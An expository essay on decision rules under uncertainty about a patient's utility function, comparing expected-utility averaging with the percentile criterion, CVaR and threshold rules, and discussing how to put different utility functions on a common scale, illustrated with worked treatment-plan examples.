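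Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, restate Delage and Mannor's problem for uncertain rewards. The chooser looks for a policy π and a number y so as to

maximise y, subject to P(V(π) ≥ y) ≥ c,

where V(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward. For any one set of rewards, V(π) averages over the random course of events. The probability P ranges over the possible sets of rewards. This is the percentile criterion again, with policies in place of treatment plans.

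Delage and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard for general distributions of rewards, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. With three plans and four utility functions, the calculation takes a minute by hand, but a system with 50 states and two actions in each has more than a quadrillion policies. Averaging is still practical at that size because the mean reward function can replace the whole prior. The percentile criterion doesn't allow this replacement. In effect, the chooser must also decide under which reward functions the policy may do badly. With 100 equally likely functions and a confidence level of 90%, these can be any ten of the functions, and there are about 17 trillion ways to select the ten. This is an intuition for why the problem is hard, not the proof.

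### The normal distribution

The problem becomes much easier if the uncertain utilities follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve for several quantities at once. An option's score is a weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes, so it also follows a normal distribution. Call its mean m and its standard deviation σ. The mean is the option's average utility, as before. The variance is

σ² = Σₛ Σₜ Pr(s | d) × Pr(t | d) × Cov(u(s), u(t)),

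where s and t both run over the outcomes and Cov measures how far two utilities tend to be high or low together.

The probability that the score reaches y is Φ((m − y) / σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most x. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) = c. The requirement holds as long as (m − y) / σ is at least z, so the highest level that satisfies it is

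VaR(d, c) = m − z × σ.

The percentile criterion therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average. The multiplier z is 0 at a confidence level of 50%, about 0.67 at 75%, 1.28 at 90% and 1.64 at 95%.

Suppose one option has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and another has mean 8 and standard deviation 1. At 60% confidence, their VaRs are about 9.0 and 7.7, so the first option is better. At 90%, they are about 4.9 and 6.7, so the second is better. The VaRs are equal, at 7.33, when 10 − 4z = 8 − z, which gives z = 2/3 and a confidence level of about 75%. A chooser who fixes a threshold y instead of a confidence level maximises (m − y) / σ, and also switches at 7.33. The first option is more likely to reach thresholds above that level, and the second is more likely to reach lower ones.

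The same formula works for policies. V(π) is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the share of discounted time the policy spends taking a given action in a given state. The problem is to choose the shares that maximise m − z × σ. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that this makes Delage and Mannor's normal case a *second-order cone program*, which standard software can solve efficiently. This holds for confidence levels of 50% or more. Below 50%, z is negative, so the rule favours policies whose value is more uncertain.

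Nguyen and colleagues work through Delage and Mannor's machine replacement example with their own numbers. A factory owner decides at each stage whether to repair an ageing machine, which passes through ten states from new to nearly worn out. A repair will probably make the machine as good as new, but it costs between 10 and 10.9 on average, on top of a fixed cost. Leaving the machine alone adds no cost on average until the tenth state, where the risk of a breakdown raises the average to 5. All the costs are uncertain, most of all in the tenth state.

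At 90% confidence with normally distributed costs, the best policy never repairs in the first nine states and repairs with probability 90% in the tenth. Maximising the average never requires randomising, but randomising seems to help here because it spreads the owner's risk over two uncertain costs instead of one.

Nguyen and colleagues also consider an owner who knows the means and covariances of the costs but not the shape of their distribution. A guarantee that holds for every shape requires replacing z with √(c / (1 − c)), which is 3 at 90% confidence instead of 1.28. The resulting policy is more cautious and also repairs with probability 64% in the ninth state.

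The normal formula can mislead when the prior consists of a few distinct types of patient. The three treatment plans have standard deviations of about 31.3, 14.1 and 1.1. With z = 1.28, the formula gives 37.4 for plan A, 43.2 for B and 48.4 for C, which makes C look best. The correct values are 20, 62 and 50, so the right choice is B. Plan B's standard deviation comes almost entirely from its score of 0 under the fourth function, which the rule should disregard at 90% confidence. Chajewska and Koller's prior for prenatal testing also has separate types of patient, so it could cause the same problem. An adviser with such a prior could instead draw 1,000 utility functions from it, score each plan under all of them and use the plan's 100th lowest score as an estimate of its VaR at 90%.

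### Guarding against a set of possibilities

Researchers often approximate the percentile criterion by choosing a set of possibilities with at least the required probability and then maximising the worst result within it. The guarantee is valid because the truth lies in the set with at least that probability, but how good the guarantee is depends on the choice of set.

Suppose our patient's adviser wants 80% confidence. The first and second utility functions together have exactly that probability, and plan A's worst score under them is 80. The first, second and fourth functions together have a probability of 85%, which is also enough, but the worst scores under them are 10 for A, 0 for B and 45 for C. An adviser who used this larger set would recommend C, which guarantees 45, even though A guarantees 80 at the required confidence.

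Behzadian and colleagues found the same effect in a problem where the rewards are known but the probabilities of the outcomes are not. A single action leads to one of three results, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The prior gives the bad result an average probability of about 4 or 5%. With 80% confidence, a standard set that treats all three results alike guarantees only −0.06. A set of about the same volume, but narrow in the direction that matters for the reward, guarantees 0.16. The exact answer is about 0.15 (the small difference presumably comes from random sampling). *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the example with a standard set built from 100 samples and gets 0.025, still far too low. A poor experimental result may therefore come from an overly cautious approximation rather than the percentile criterion itself.

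### Reasons for having a threshold

The most practical argument for the percentile criterion is that it gives the adviser a guarantee to state. An adviser who chooses plan B can say that, with 95% probability, it is worth at least 62 to the patient. Behzadian and colleagues stress that such a figure helps people avoid unpleasant surprises. If it is too low, they can collect more data or try another approach before committing. Plan A's average of 77.5 is less informative because the plan doesn't score 77.5 under any of the patient's possible utility functions, and the only score near it is 80.

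But a guarantee can be useful without determining the choice. An adviser who recommends plan A for its high average can add that it has an 80% chance of being worth at least 80 and a 20% chance of being worth 20 or less. The patient then knows more than they would from the average or the guarantee alone. So this argument supports reporting the distribution of scores, but it does not show that the adviser should maximise the score guaranteed with a given probability.

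Protection against disappointment is a somewhat better reason. If the adviser recommends plan A and the third or fourth utility function turns out to be right, the patient gets at least 57.5 less than the average led them to expect. Plan B, with its guarantee of 62, has only a 5% chance of falling short, although it would then fall short by the full 62. Behzadian and colleagues similarly claim that policies designed with the percentile criterion are less likely to fail catastrophically because of errors in the model. This is plausible when the confidence level is high and the failures are common enough to affect the chosen percentile. It does not hold for failures less likely than the permitted chance of a shortfall.

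Some problems also have a natural minimum. A treatment may have to be better than no treatment, or a travel-booking assistant may have to find a trip that its user would take. The important distinction is then between success and failure, and it can be easier to define success than to decide how much better a score of 100 is than a score of 65. This supports using the fixed-threshold criterion or constrained averaging. It is a weaker argument for the percentile criterion, which lets the utility level fall as low as necessary to meet the confidence level. At 90% confidence, the percentile criterion would still select a plan if every available plan were worse than no treatment.

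The argument for averaging from the axioms doesn't rely on repetition, so it applies to a single choice as much as to many. Some people defend thresholds because they think averages matter only in the long run, and a patient makes this choice once. That would be a good reply to a defense of averaging based on its results over thousands of cases, but it doesn't address the argument from the axioms.

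### Rules that need only a ranking

Because it is difficult to put exact numbers on rewards, Weng (2012), in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, proposes two rules for decision-makers who can rank the possible rewards but cannot say how much better one is than another. One rule maximises the probability of doing at least as well as a reference point. The other maximises a *quantile*, the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. VaR is a quantile of an option's scores.

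The reference point can be uncertain too. Suppose the patient's current treatment is equally likely to score 45 or 60, independently of how the new plan scores. Plan A does at least as well with probability 80%, B with 95% and C with 50%. Each probability is the plan's average score after replacing scores below 45 with 0, scores from 45 up to 60 with one half, and scores of 60 or more with 1. Weng notes that every rule of this kind is formally the same as maximising expected utility. The fixed-threshold criterion is the simplest case, in which a score counts as 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so the function v in Houlding's proof is a single step.

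Unlike averaging, the percentile criterion needs only the ranking of the scores. If the adviser squared every score in the table, the choice at each confidence level would stay the same. Averaging, however, would switch from plan A to plan B if the adviser compressed the scores above 62 enough. An adviser who trusts the order of the scores but not their spacing therefore has a reason to use the percentile criterion. The ranking must still be valid across different utility functions, and calculating the scores requires the spacing of the utilities within each function.

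Charles Manski's *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1988) studies both the probability of reaching a threshold and quantiles as alternatives to expected utility. Christopher Chambers's *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* (2009) considers rules that summarise a distribution in one number. If that number never falls when the distribution improves at every level, and any order-preserving relabelling of the scores relabels the number in the same way, then, given a technical continuity condition, the rule must be a quantile. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for the percentile criterion, because it starts from a limit on what the adviser knows and doesn't assume any special concern with thresholds.

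Marzena Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derived the rule from preferences between options in Savage's framework of states and consequences. Her axioms replace the sure-thing principle with the requirement, roughly, that each option has a pivotal event whose result fixes the option's value. For plan A at 90% confidence, the pivotal event is that the third utility function is right. Plan A's score under that function, 20, is its VaR, and raising the 100 to 1,000 or lowering the 10 to 0 would not change it. Rostek's theorem shows what a quantile maximiser is committed to, but it may not persuade someone who finds the percentile criterion strange, because they will probably find the axiom about pivotal events equally strange.

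Some people seem to choose this way. In *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, Luciano de Castro and colleagues (2022) had participants choose between pairs of lotteries, then fitted quantile maximisation and expected utility to each person's choices. Quantile maximisation fitted better for a considerable minority. In an earlier study by John Payne (2005), *It Is Whether You Win or Lose*, people who could improve one outcome of a gamble cared a good deal about the overall chance of ending up ahead, which is consistent with the fixed-threshold criterion. Both experiments used gambles for money. They provide little evidence about how people choose when they are unsure of someone's values, and they can't settle how an adviser ought to choose.

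### The sure-thing principle again

Plans D and E illustrated how the percentile criterion violates the sure-thing principle, under which a score that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. In a smaller example that shows exactly where the choice reverses, both plans score k under the third function.

| Patient's utility function | Probability | Plan F | Plan G |
|---|---|---|---|
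| First | 0.85 | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0 | 6 |
| Third | 0.05 | k | k |

Let the confidence level be 90%. If k = 0, plan F reaches 10 with probability only 85%, so its VaR is 0. Plan G reaches 6 with probability 95%, so G ranks higher. If k = 10, F reaches 10 with probability 90% and ranks higher, because G's VaR is still 6. For any k from 0 to 10, F's VaR is k, so the choice switches from G to F when k passes 6. F's average utility is 2.8 higher than G's throughout this range.

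The fixed-threshold criterion avoids the problem because it is a form of averaging. Whatever k is, plan G is 10 percentage points more likely than F to meet a threshold of 6, and F is 85 points more likely than G to meet a threshold of 8. Someone who likes thresholds but wants to keep the sure-thing principle can therefore fix the utility level instead of the probability. Constrained averaging can still violate the principle. If the requirement is a score of 6 with probability 90%, F fails when k = 0, which leaves G. When k = 10, both plans pass, and F is chosen because of its higher average, 9.0 against 6.2.

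A defender of the percentile criterion can argue that k is relevant. The criterion allows the adviser a 10% probability of falling short. If k = 0, both plans fall short under the third function, which uses up half of that allowance, and the remaining 5% isn't enough to cover plan F's failure under the second function. If k = 10, the whole allowance is available, which is just enough to cover that failure. On this view, the shared score determines how much further risk the adviser can take, much as an unavoidable bill affects whether a family can afford a holiday.

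The comparison with a family budget is not quite right, because the family has to pay for both the bill and the holiday, while the patient has only one utility function. If it is the second, a plan's score under the third makes no difference to them, so it's hard to see how that score could be a reason to give them plan G. A better defence is that the adviser owes someone a guarantee about the plan as a whole. For instance, a hospital might have promised that its recommendations will be acceptable to at least 90% of its patients. Some of those patients have the second function and others have the third, so a failure that the hospital can't prevent in one group leaves less room for failures in the other.

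## Putting different utility functions on a common scale

The calculations with the three treatment plans all assumed a common scale, but the patient's preferences don't determine one. The adviser could multiply every score under the fourth function by 20 and still describe the same preferences. Such rescaling doesn't affect the choice when there is only one utility function, but it can determine the choice when the adviser has to combine several.

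### How a change of scale alters the choice

The second and third rows of this table each rescale one utility function without changing the patient's preferences under any function.

| Change | Average of A, B, C | Averaging picks | 90% VaR of A, B, C | Percentile criterion picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5, 61.3, 49.75 | A | 20, 62, 50 | B |
| Fourth function's scores × 20 | 87, 61.3, 92.5 | C | 20, 62, 50 | B |
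| Third function's scores + 60 | 86.5, 70.3, 58.75 | A | 80, 65, 50 | A |

The first three functions contribute 29.5 points to plan A's lead over plan C in average score. Under the fourth, C leads by 35 points, which adds 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 points to C's side after weighting by the function's probability. If the adviser multiplies the fourth function's scores by more than 29.5 / 1.75, or about 17, C has the higher average, but the VaRs at 90% do not change.

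Adding 60 to every score under the third function raises each plan's average by 0.15 × 60 = 9, so A still has the highest average. But A's VaR was only 20 because A scored 20 under that function. That score is now 80, so A reaches at least 80 with probability 95%, and the percentile criterion selects A instead of B.

Averaging therefore needs comparable *units*, because the adviser must be able to compare the gain from having plan A instead of C under the first function with the loss under the fourth. The percentile criterion needs comparable *levels*, because the adviser must be able to tell whether a patient with the third function is worse off under plan A than a patient with the first function is under plan B. Multiplying one function's scores alone can also change how levels compare. For example, multiplying the third function's scores by 3.3 would raise plan A's VaR to 66, just above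 plan B's 65.

| Rule | Changes to the scores that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|
| Averaging | The same positive multiplier for every function, and a separate constant for each |
| Percentile criterion | Any order-preserving change, if it is the same for every function |
| Fixed threshold, one level for all functions | The same, if the threshold changes with the scores |
| Fixed threshold, set separately for each function | A separate order-preserving change for each function, if its threshold changes too |

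The order-preserving changes apply only to the finished scores, not to the utilities of the medical outcomes.

The rule in the last row doesn't need a common scale. Suppose plan C is the patient's current treatment, and the adviser wants the new plan most likely to be at least as good. Plan A is at least as good as C under the first two functions, which have a combined probability of 80%, and plan B is under the first three, which have 95%. Each comparison uses only one utility function, so changing the scale can't affect it. The duty to avoid harm doesn't need a common scale either, because the adviser only has to know which plans are worse than no treatment under each function. The drawback of the rule is that a plan slightly better than the current treatment counts as much as one that is far better.

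### Shared best and worst outcomes

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, warned that decisions made by averaging depend on how the chooser represents each utility function. He looked to the axioms of decision theory for conditions under which averaging is sensible. According to Houlding, the condition Boutilier arrived at is *extremum equivalence*, which requires that the same outcome be the best under every candidate function and have the same utility under each, and likewise for the worst outcome.

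When both parts hold, the standard-gamble argument for averaging goes through, because its two prizes are worth the same whichever function is right.

Boutilier also discusses what such conditions mean for preference elicitation. An interviewer can't discover the common scale by asking more standard gamble questions, because the answers only place each outcome between the respondent's own best and worst. A utility of 0.8 from someone whose worst outcome is death isn't comparable with 0.8 from someone whose worst outcome is a long illness. An interviewer can often satisfy the first part of the condition by anchoring every question to full health and immediate death, even if no available plan leads to either. The second part is an assumption about how much those anchors are worth, and a prior estimated from a database of such interviews will include that assumption even if no one has defended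 it.

The first part is sometimes easy. Houlding considers a prize between 0 and 100 and a chooser who is unsure how averse to risk she is. More is always better, so every candidate function has the same best and worst prize. His three functions have the form log(r + θ), where r is the prize and θ is 10, 20 or 30. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, they give a prize of 50 the utilities 0.75, 0.70 and 0.67. If the three are equally likely, the average is 0.705, so a prize of 50 is as good as a 70.5% chance of 100. If the scale instead made a tiny gain from zero worth the same under each function, that figure would be 69.8%. The choice of scale makes little difference here because the three functions are so similar.

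The choice of scale matters more when the possible utility functions disagree about which outcome is best. Someone who may turn out to prefer either apples or bananas has no single best fruit, and Houlding considers extremum equivalence unreasonable for many decisions of this kind.

### Houlding's construction

Houlding instead compares pairs, each made up of an outcome and the utility function under which the person experiences it. The chooser assigns 1 to the best of all these pairs and 0 to the worst. For every other function, she then judges what chance of the best pair, with the worst pair otherwise, would be as good as the function's best outcome, and what chance would be as good as its worst. These two chances fix the function's unit and zero, so the scale can be used for both averaging and thresholds.

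In his medical example, a result has a score s for freedom from side effects and a score t for speed of recovery, each between 0 and 1. The patient may care only about recovery, with utility t, or about both equally, with utility 0.5s + 0.5t. The best pair is a perfect result for someone who cares only about recovery, and the worst pair is the worst result for the same person. The patient judges that a perfect result under the second function is as good as a 70% chance of the best pair, and that the worst result under it is as good as a 20% chance. The second function therefore has to run from 0.2 to 0.7, which makes it 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t) + 0.2. (Houlding prints 0.4 and 0.3 for the multiplier and the constant, but these would put the worst result at 0.3.)

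Suppose the two functions are equally likely, and one treatment gives a fast recovery with bad side effects (s = 0, t = 0.8) while another gives a slower recovery with no side effects (s = 1, t = 0.5).

| | Fast treatment | Gentle treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about recovery | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cares about both, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| Cares about both, scaled from 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
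| Average | 0.600 | 0.5375 |

The two functions have the same best and worst results, but Boutilier's scale favours the gentle treatment and Houlding's favours the fast one. Agreement about which outcomes are best and worst does not determine how much better the best is than the worst.

Houlding sees a drawback in his own method. A chooser who could compare every outcome under every function would already know her preferences outright, and there would be little left to be uncertain about. Two questions per function is a compromise, though with very many candidate functions he thinks the task may become impossible. Her answers will also reflect any dislike she has of gambling on her own preferences. (Houlding and Coolen (2011), in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, give the name *trial aversion* to a reluctance to choose options whose utility is very uncertain.)

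An adviser who can't question the patient has to supply the answers, which means judging how well off one sort of person is compared with another. The remaining methods are meant to avoid this kind of judgement.

### Rescaling by formula

The simplest formula gives the best available plan under each function a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0.

| Patient's utility function | Probability | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
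|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |

The averages are now 0.81 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.16 for C, and the VaRs at 90% are 0, 0.3 and 0. A is still the best choice by average, and B by the percentile criterion.

*intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post about comparing moral theories, lists several other formulas. *Max-mean* normalisation sets the average score of the options to 0 and the best score to 1. One unit is then the amount of utility that someone who knew nothing about their own preferences, and would otherwise choose at random, would give up to learn them. On this scale, the three plans average 0.58, 0.00 and −0.58, and their VaRs at 90% are −1.33, −0.24 and −1.00. Another formula sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, which gives averages of 0.82, −0.05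 and −0.76, and VaRs of −1.36, −0.32 and −1.22. The two choices stay the same under both formulas.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats comparing utility across people and comparing value across moral theories as formally the same problem. It claims that equalising the variance of the utility functions is the most plausible way to give each person or theory an "equal say". For sums over people, *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives an axiomatic treatment of utility functions scaled from 0 to 1.

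All of these formulas assume how strong the preferences under each function are relative to the others, which is what a common scale was supposed to establish. Suppose the fourth function had given the plans 44, 44 and 45, because a patient with those preferences would hardly mind which treatment they got. Rescaling from 0 to 1 turns this into 0, 0 and 1, so a faint preference counts as much as a matter of life and death. Equal influence is a sensible rule for a vote, but the adviser wants to know how much the patient stands to lose, which may well be more under some functions than under others. When the adviser has no information about strength of preference, treating the functions alike is perhaps a reasonable default, but it is still a guess about the patient.

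Rescaling also lets a plan that nobody would choose change the result. Suppose the adviser adds plan H, which scores 60, 60, 0 and 5 under the four functions on the original scale, so it is worse than plan A under all of them. The range under the third function now runs from 0 to 62, which raises plan A's rescaled score under that function from 0 to 0.32. Plan A's VaR at 90% also rises, to just above plan B's 0.30, so the percentile criterion switches from B to A.

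*Intertheoretic utility comparison* claims that no normalisation can be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying if it always leads to an efficient compromise and doesn't simply follow one utility function. For example, a survey respondent who knows that the clinic will rescale answers to run from 0 to 1 can gain influence by rating their favourite plan at 1 and all the others at 0.

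Rescaling separately for each decision can also lead to a series of choices that is worse under every utility function. Suppose there are three equally likely utility functions and three decisions, each between acting and doing nothing. In each decision, acting is better by 1 point under two of the functions and worse by 3 under the third, which is a different function each time. After rescaling from 0 to 1, acting averages 2/3 and doing nothing 1/3, so the chooser acts every time. Whichever function is right, the chooser gains 1 point twice and loses 3 once, ending up 1 point worse off than if they had done nothing each time. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that this sort of failure affects variance normalisation and several other rules that try to avoid comparisons between moral theories.

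The chooser can avoid both problems by fixing the scale once, over every outcome that could arise. But some utility functions have no best or worst conceivable outcome, and even for those that do, the choice of anchors can still matter. Suppose two functions both rank x above y above z, with scores of 10, 5 and 0 under one and 10, 9 and 0 under the other. The gap between x and z is already equal under both, but making the gap between x and y equal requires multiplying the second function by 5.

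The adviser could also use money as the common unit, by asking how much the patient would pay to have one plan instead of another under each function. Suppose the patient would pay $100 a point under the first three functions and $2,000 a point under the fourth. In dollars, the fourth function's scores are 20 times as large relative to the others, and averaging picks plan C. But the adviser can't tell from the payments whether a patient with the fourth function cares more about treatment or just cares less about money. Comparing different patients this way has the further problem that richer patients can pay more. Willingness to pay also measures only differences between plans, and a threshold needs levels.

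An adviser may not need an exact scale, however. If the original scores are roughly comparable, plan A remains the choice under averaging unless the third function's scores should be multiplied by more than about 3.6, the fourth's multiplied by more than 17, or the first's divided by more than 13. Plan B remains the choice under the percentile rule unless the adviser has misjudged the level of one of the functions by 45 points or more. Judging whether an error of that size is plausible is much easier than determining the exact scale.

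### Why choices don't reveal the scale

The scale is hard to learn from people's choices. This is an old problem in the theory of *state-dependent utility*, where the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. Houlding gives the example of someone who would rather win £100 by backing the racehorse Red Rum than by backing Desert Orchid. If he bets on Red Rum at equal odds, he may think Red Rum is more likely to win, or he may simply enjoy that win more.

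HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* gives the general result that if preferences obey the basic axioms, there is a function uₛ for each state s such that an option's value is the sum, over states, of the expected value of uₛ. The formula has no separate probabilities because each uₛ already includes the weight of its state. Extracting probabilities requires adding Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, but that assumption fails when the states are themselves utility functions.

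The economist David Kreps met the same obstacle in 1979, in a model of people who prefer to keep their options open. A diner who books a restaurant today may not know whether she will want fish or steak tomorrow, so she values a menu with both. In the version of the model that adds across future preferences, the value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σᵤ P(u) × max u(x), with the maximum over the dishes x in M.

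Suppose she is equally likely to want fish or steak, and the dish she wants will be worth 10 and the other 0. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 5, and a menu with both is worth 10. Suppose instead that she will want fish with probability 20% and value it at 25, or want steak with probability 80% and value it at 6.25. Each menu is worth the same as before, so we can't distinguish the two cases from her choices among menus.

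Later economists let the menus contain lotteries. Choices then reveal, essentially uniquely, which future preferences the person considers possible, but they still don't separate the probability of a preference from its scale. Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski (2021) model a person who learns about the world while contemplating how to value the options, and so ends up with a joint distribution over beliefs and utilities.

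This ambiguity may not matter for averaging. Suppose one adviser gives the fourth function a probability of 5% and multiplies its scores by 20, while another keeps the original scores and gives it a probability of 51%. Both rank all possible plans in the same order and choose plan C. Predicting or imitating their choices requires only the product of probability and scale, but applying the percentile criterion requires the probability itself. At 90% confidence, the criterion selects plan B for the first adviser and plan C for the second. A prior inferred from behaviour by assuming that people average could therefore reproduce the advisers' choices perfectly and still be useless for setting a threshold.

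How consistently a person chooses doesn't supply the missing information either. In the standard model of noisy choice, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals α times the difference in their utilities, where α measures how sensitive the person's choices are to utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that doubling the utilities and halving α leaves every choice probability unchanged. A patient who picks plan A seven times out of eight may therefore care a great deal, or may care mildly and choose carefully. The paper fixes the lowest utility at 0 and the highest at 1 so that α has a definite meaning, but this convention gives no evidence that two people whose utilities both run from 0 to 1 have the same amount at stake.

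### When the prior describes a population

The probabilities in the table can also stand for shares of a population, as they did for the clinic with 1,000 patients. If the clinic must give all of them the same plan, averaging picks A, which has the highest average utility per patient, and the percentile criterion at 90% picks B, which gives 950 patients a utility of at least 62. Putting the utility functions on a common scale then means comparing one patient's welfare with another's, and whether anyone can do that is an old question.

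John Harsanyi connected the two readings in 1953. He imagined an observer who must choose for a society in which she has an equal chance of being any member. She is therefore uncertain which utility function will be hers, and if she follows expected utility theory on a common scale, she will choose the option with the highest average utility across members.

His better-known argument, from 1955, does not use the observer. As Broome (1990) states it in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, the argument assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes the *Pareto condition*, which says that if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if some people prefer the first option and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. If these assumptions hold,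 a sum of individual utility functions represents society's preferences.

The theorem strongly supports averaging, but it doesn't supply the common scale. Under the theorem, society's preferences match the sum of *some* set of functions that represent the individuals' preferences, and multiplying any of these functions by a positive number gives another that represents the same preferences. A clinic that multiplied the scores of the 50 patients in the fourth group by 20, and so chose plan C for everybody, would still satisfy every condition of the theorem.

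Broome also points out that if people's probabilities may differ, the same conditions imply that everyone must agree about the probability of every event. So if patients disagree about how likely an operation is to work, the clinic's preferences cannot satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto condition. The clinic could respond by respecting patients' preferences about final results and using the doctors' probabilities for everything else, but Broome replies that results and risks are hard to separate. In his example, how much someone wants a swim with friends depends on how likely they think cramp is, and how bad cramp would be depends on the chance of drowning. A patient's rating of life with side effects may likewise include their own guess about whether the side effects will get worse.

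Social choice theorists have worked out what follows from each kind of comparison. Kenneth Arrow proved that if a method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets a few mild conditions, one person dictates the result. One of those conditions is that the ranking of two options must not depend on what people think of a third. Amartya Sen later showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences can be measured but not compared with other people's. The formulas that rescale each function avoid this result by violating the condition about third options, as happened with plan H.

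Comparable units are enough to escape without breaking it. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if units are comparable but levels are not, a rule that treats people alike and respects the Pareto condition must add up utilities. Gevers, in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings* (1979), and Kevin Roberts, in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980), found that if levels are comparable but units are not, rules that treat people alike make one fixed position in the distribution decisive. If whoever holds that position under one option is strictly better off than whoever holds it under another, society must prefer the first option. The position could be that of the worst-off person, the median or any other.

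The percentile criterion is a rule of this kind. With 1,000 patients and a confidence level of 90%, it judges a plan by the welfare of the patient ranked 900th from the top. Under plan A, that patient has the third function and gets 20. These results strengthen the case for the criterion when an adviser can tell who is better off than whom but not by how much. They also show how much the criterion ignores, since the welfare of the other 999 patients matters only in determining who ranks 900th.

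The patients below that position have an obvious objection to plan B, which gives the 50 people with the fourth function a score of 0 when plan C would have given them 45. At 90% confidence, the clinic would choose plan B however bad it was for them. Averaging also favors the other patients over them, but it would stop doing so if they stood to lose enough.

The clinic can answer that plan A leaves 200 people with 20 or less, while plan B leaves only 50 that badly off. That is an advantage if the aim is to have few people below an acceptable level. But it would be a poor answer to those 50 people if they lost out in every decision the clinic made. And if the clinic keeps its promise to 95% of patients in each decision but fails a different 5% each time, then after ten decisions half of the patients have been let down once.

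## What a threshold ignores, and the alternatives

Suppose plan B's score under the fourth utility function falls from 0 to −1,000. The plan's VaR at 90% stays at 62, so the percentile criterion still selects it. But its average drops from 61.3 to 11.3, and its *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average score over the worst 10% of the prior, drops from 31 to −469.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call VaR's failure to measure the losses beyond it a very serious shortcoming. A bank that knows only its VaR can't tell whether those losses would be slightly larger or ruinous. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, makes the same complaint about requiring a design to hold up with, say, 99% probability, because the percentage alone doesn't show whether a failure would be inconvenient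 or disastrous.

The range of the common scale limits the damage this can do. If every score must lie between 0 and 100, changing the scores in a 10% tail can move an option's average by at most 10 points. A score of −1,000 requires an outcome far worse than the one scored zero, which can happen if zero stands for death and a patient regards some conditions as much worse than death.

### Thresholds and hedging

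*Hedging* means accepting a moderate result under several utility functions to avoid a very bad one under any of them. Suppose an adviser can choose option J, option K, or a coin toss between them.

| Patient's utility function | Probability | Option J | Option K | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 0.04 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Third | 0.04 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
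| VaR at 95% | | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| CVaR at 95% | | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Under each utility function, the coin toss scores halfway between J and K, because expected utility averages over the toss. J and K each reach 10 with probability 96%, but the toss does so with probability 92%, so its VaR at 95% is 5. The percentile criterion therefore ranks this hedge below J and K, although it has the same average and never scores 0. CVaR ranks the hedge above J and K, and averaging ranks all three equally.

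Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, study choice when the chooser's preferences are ambiguous. They require *quasi-concavity*, which means that a mixture of two options is never worth less than the worse of the two. VaR violates even this weak condition, since it gives the toss a value of 5 and each option a value of 10. Haskell and colleagues also prove that taking the lowest value given by several quasi-concave rules produces another quasi-concave rule. An adviser who can't decide how cautious to be can therefore combine such rules in this way without penalising hedges.

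The same example suggests why VaR is hard to maximise. Suppose the adviser uses a biased coin that picks J with probability t. The VaR at 95% is then 10 times the larger of t and 1 − t, which falls from 10 to 5 as t goes from 0 to 0.5 and then rises back to 10. The CVaR is 8 times the smaller of t and 1 − t plus 2 times the larger, which rises from 2 to 5 and then falls back to 2. CVaR is *concave* in t, which means its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. A computer can maximise a concave function by making small improvements until none remain. With VaR, that method may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) cites earlier studies that found several such peaks in investment problems. Delage and Mannor's hardness result covers the case of uncertain rewards.

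The problem can still be solved exactly when the prior contains finitely many functions. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give each function a yes-or-no variable that records whether the policy may miss the target under that function. The functions marked "yes" may have a total probability of at most 1 − c. Each variable can double the number of combinations, although good software avoids checking most of them.

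### Defining CVaR

CVaR at confidence level c is an option's average score over the worst 1 − c share of the prior. When the prior covers only a few utility functions, that share usually includes only part of one function's probability. At 90%, plan A's worst 10% is made up of the fourth function's full 5%, where A scores 10, and 5 of the third function's 15 percentage points, where A scores 20. Plan A's CVaR is therefore (0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 20) / 0.10 = 15. The same calculation gives 31 for plan B and 47.5 for plan C, so C is the best plan by this measure.

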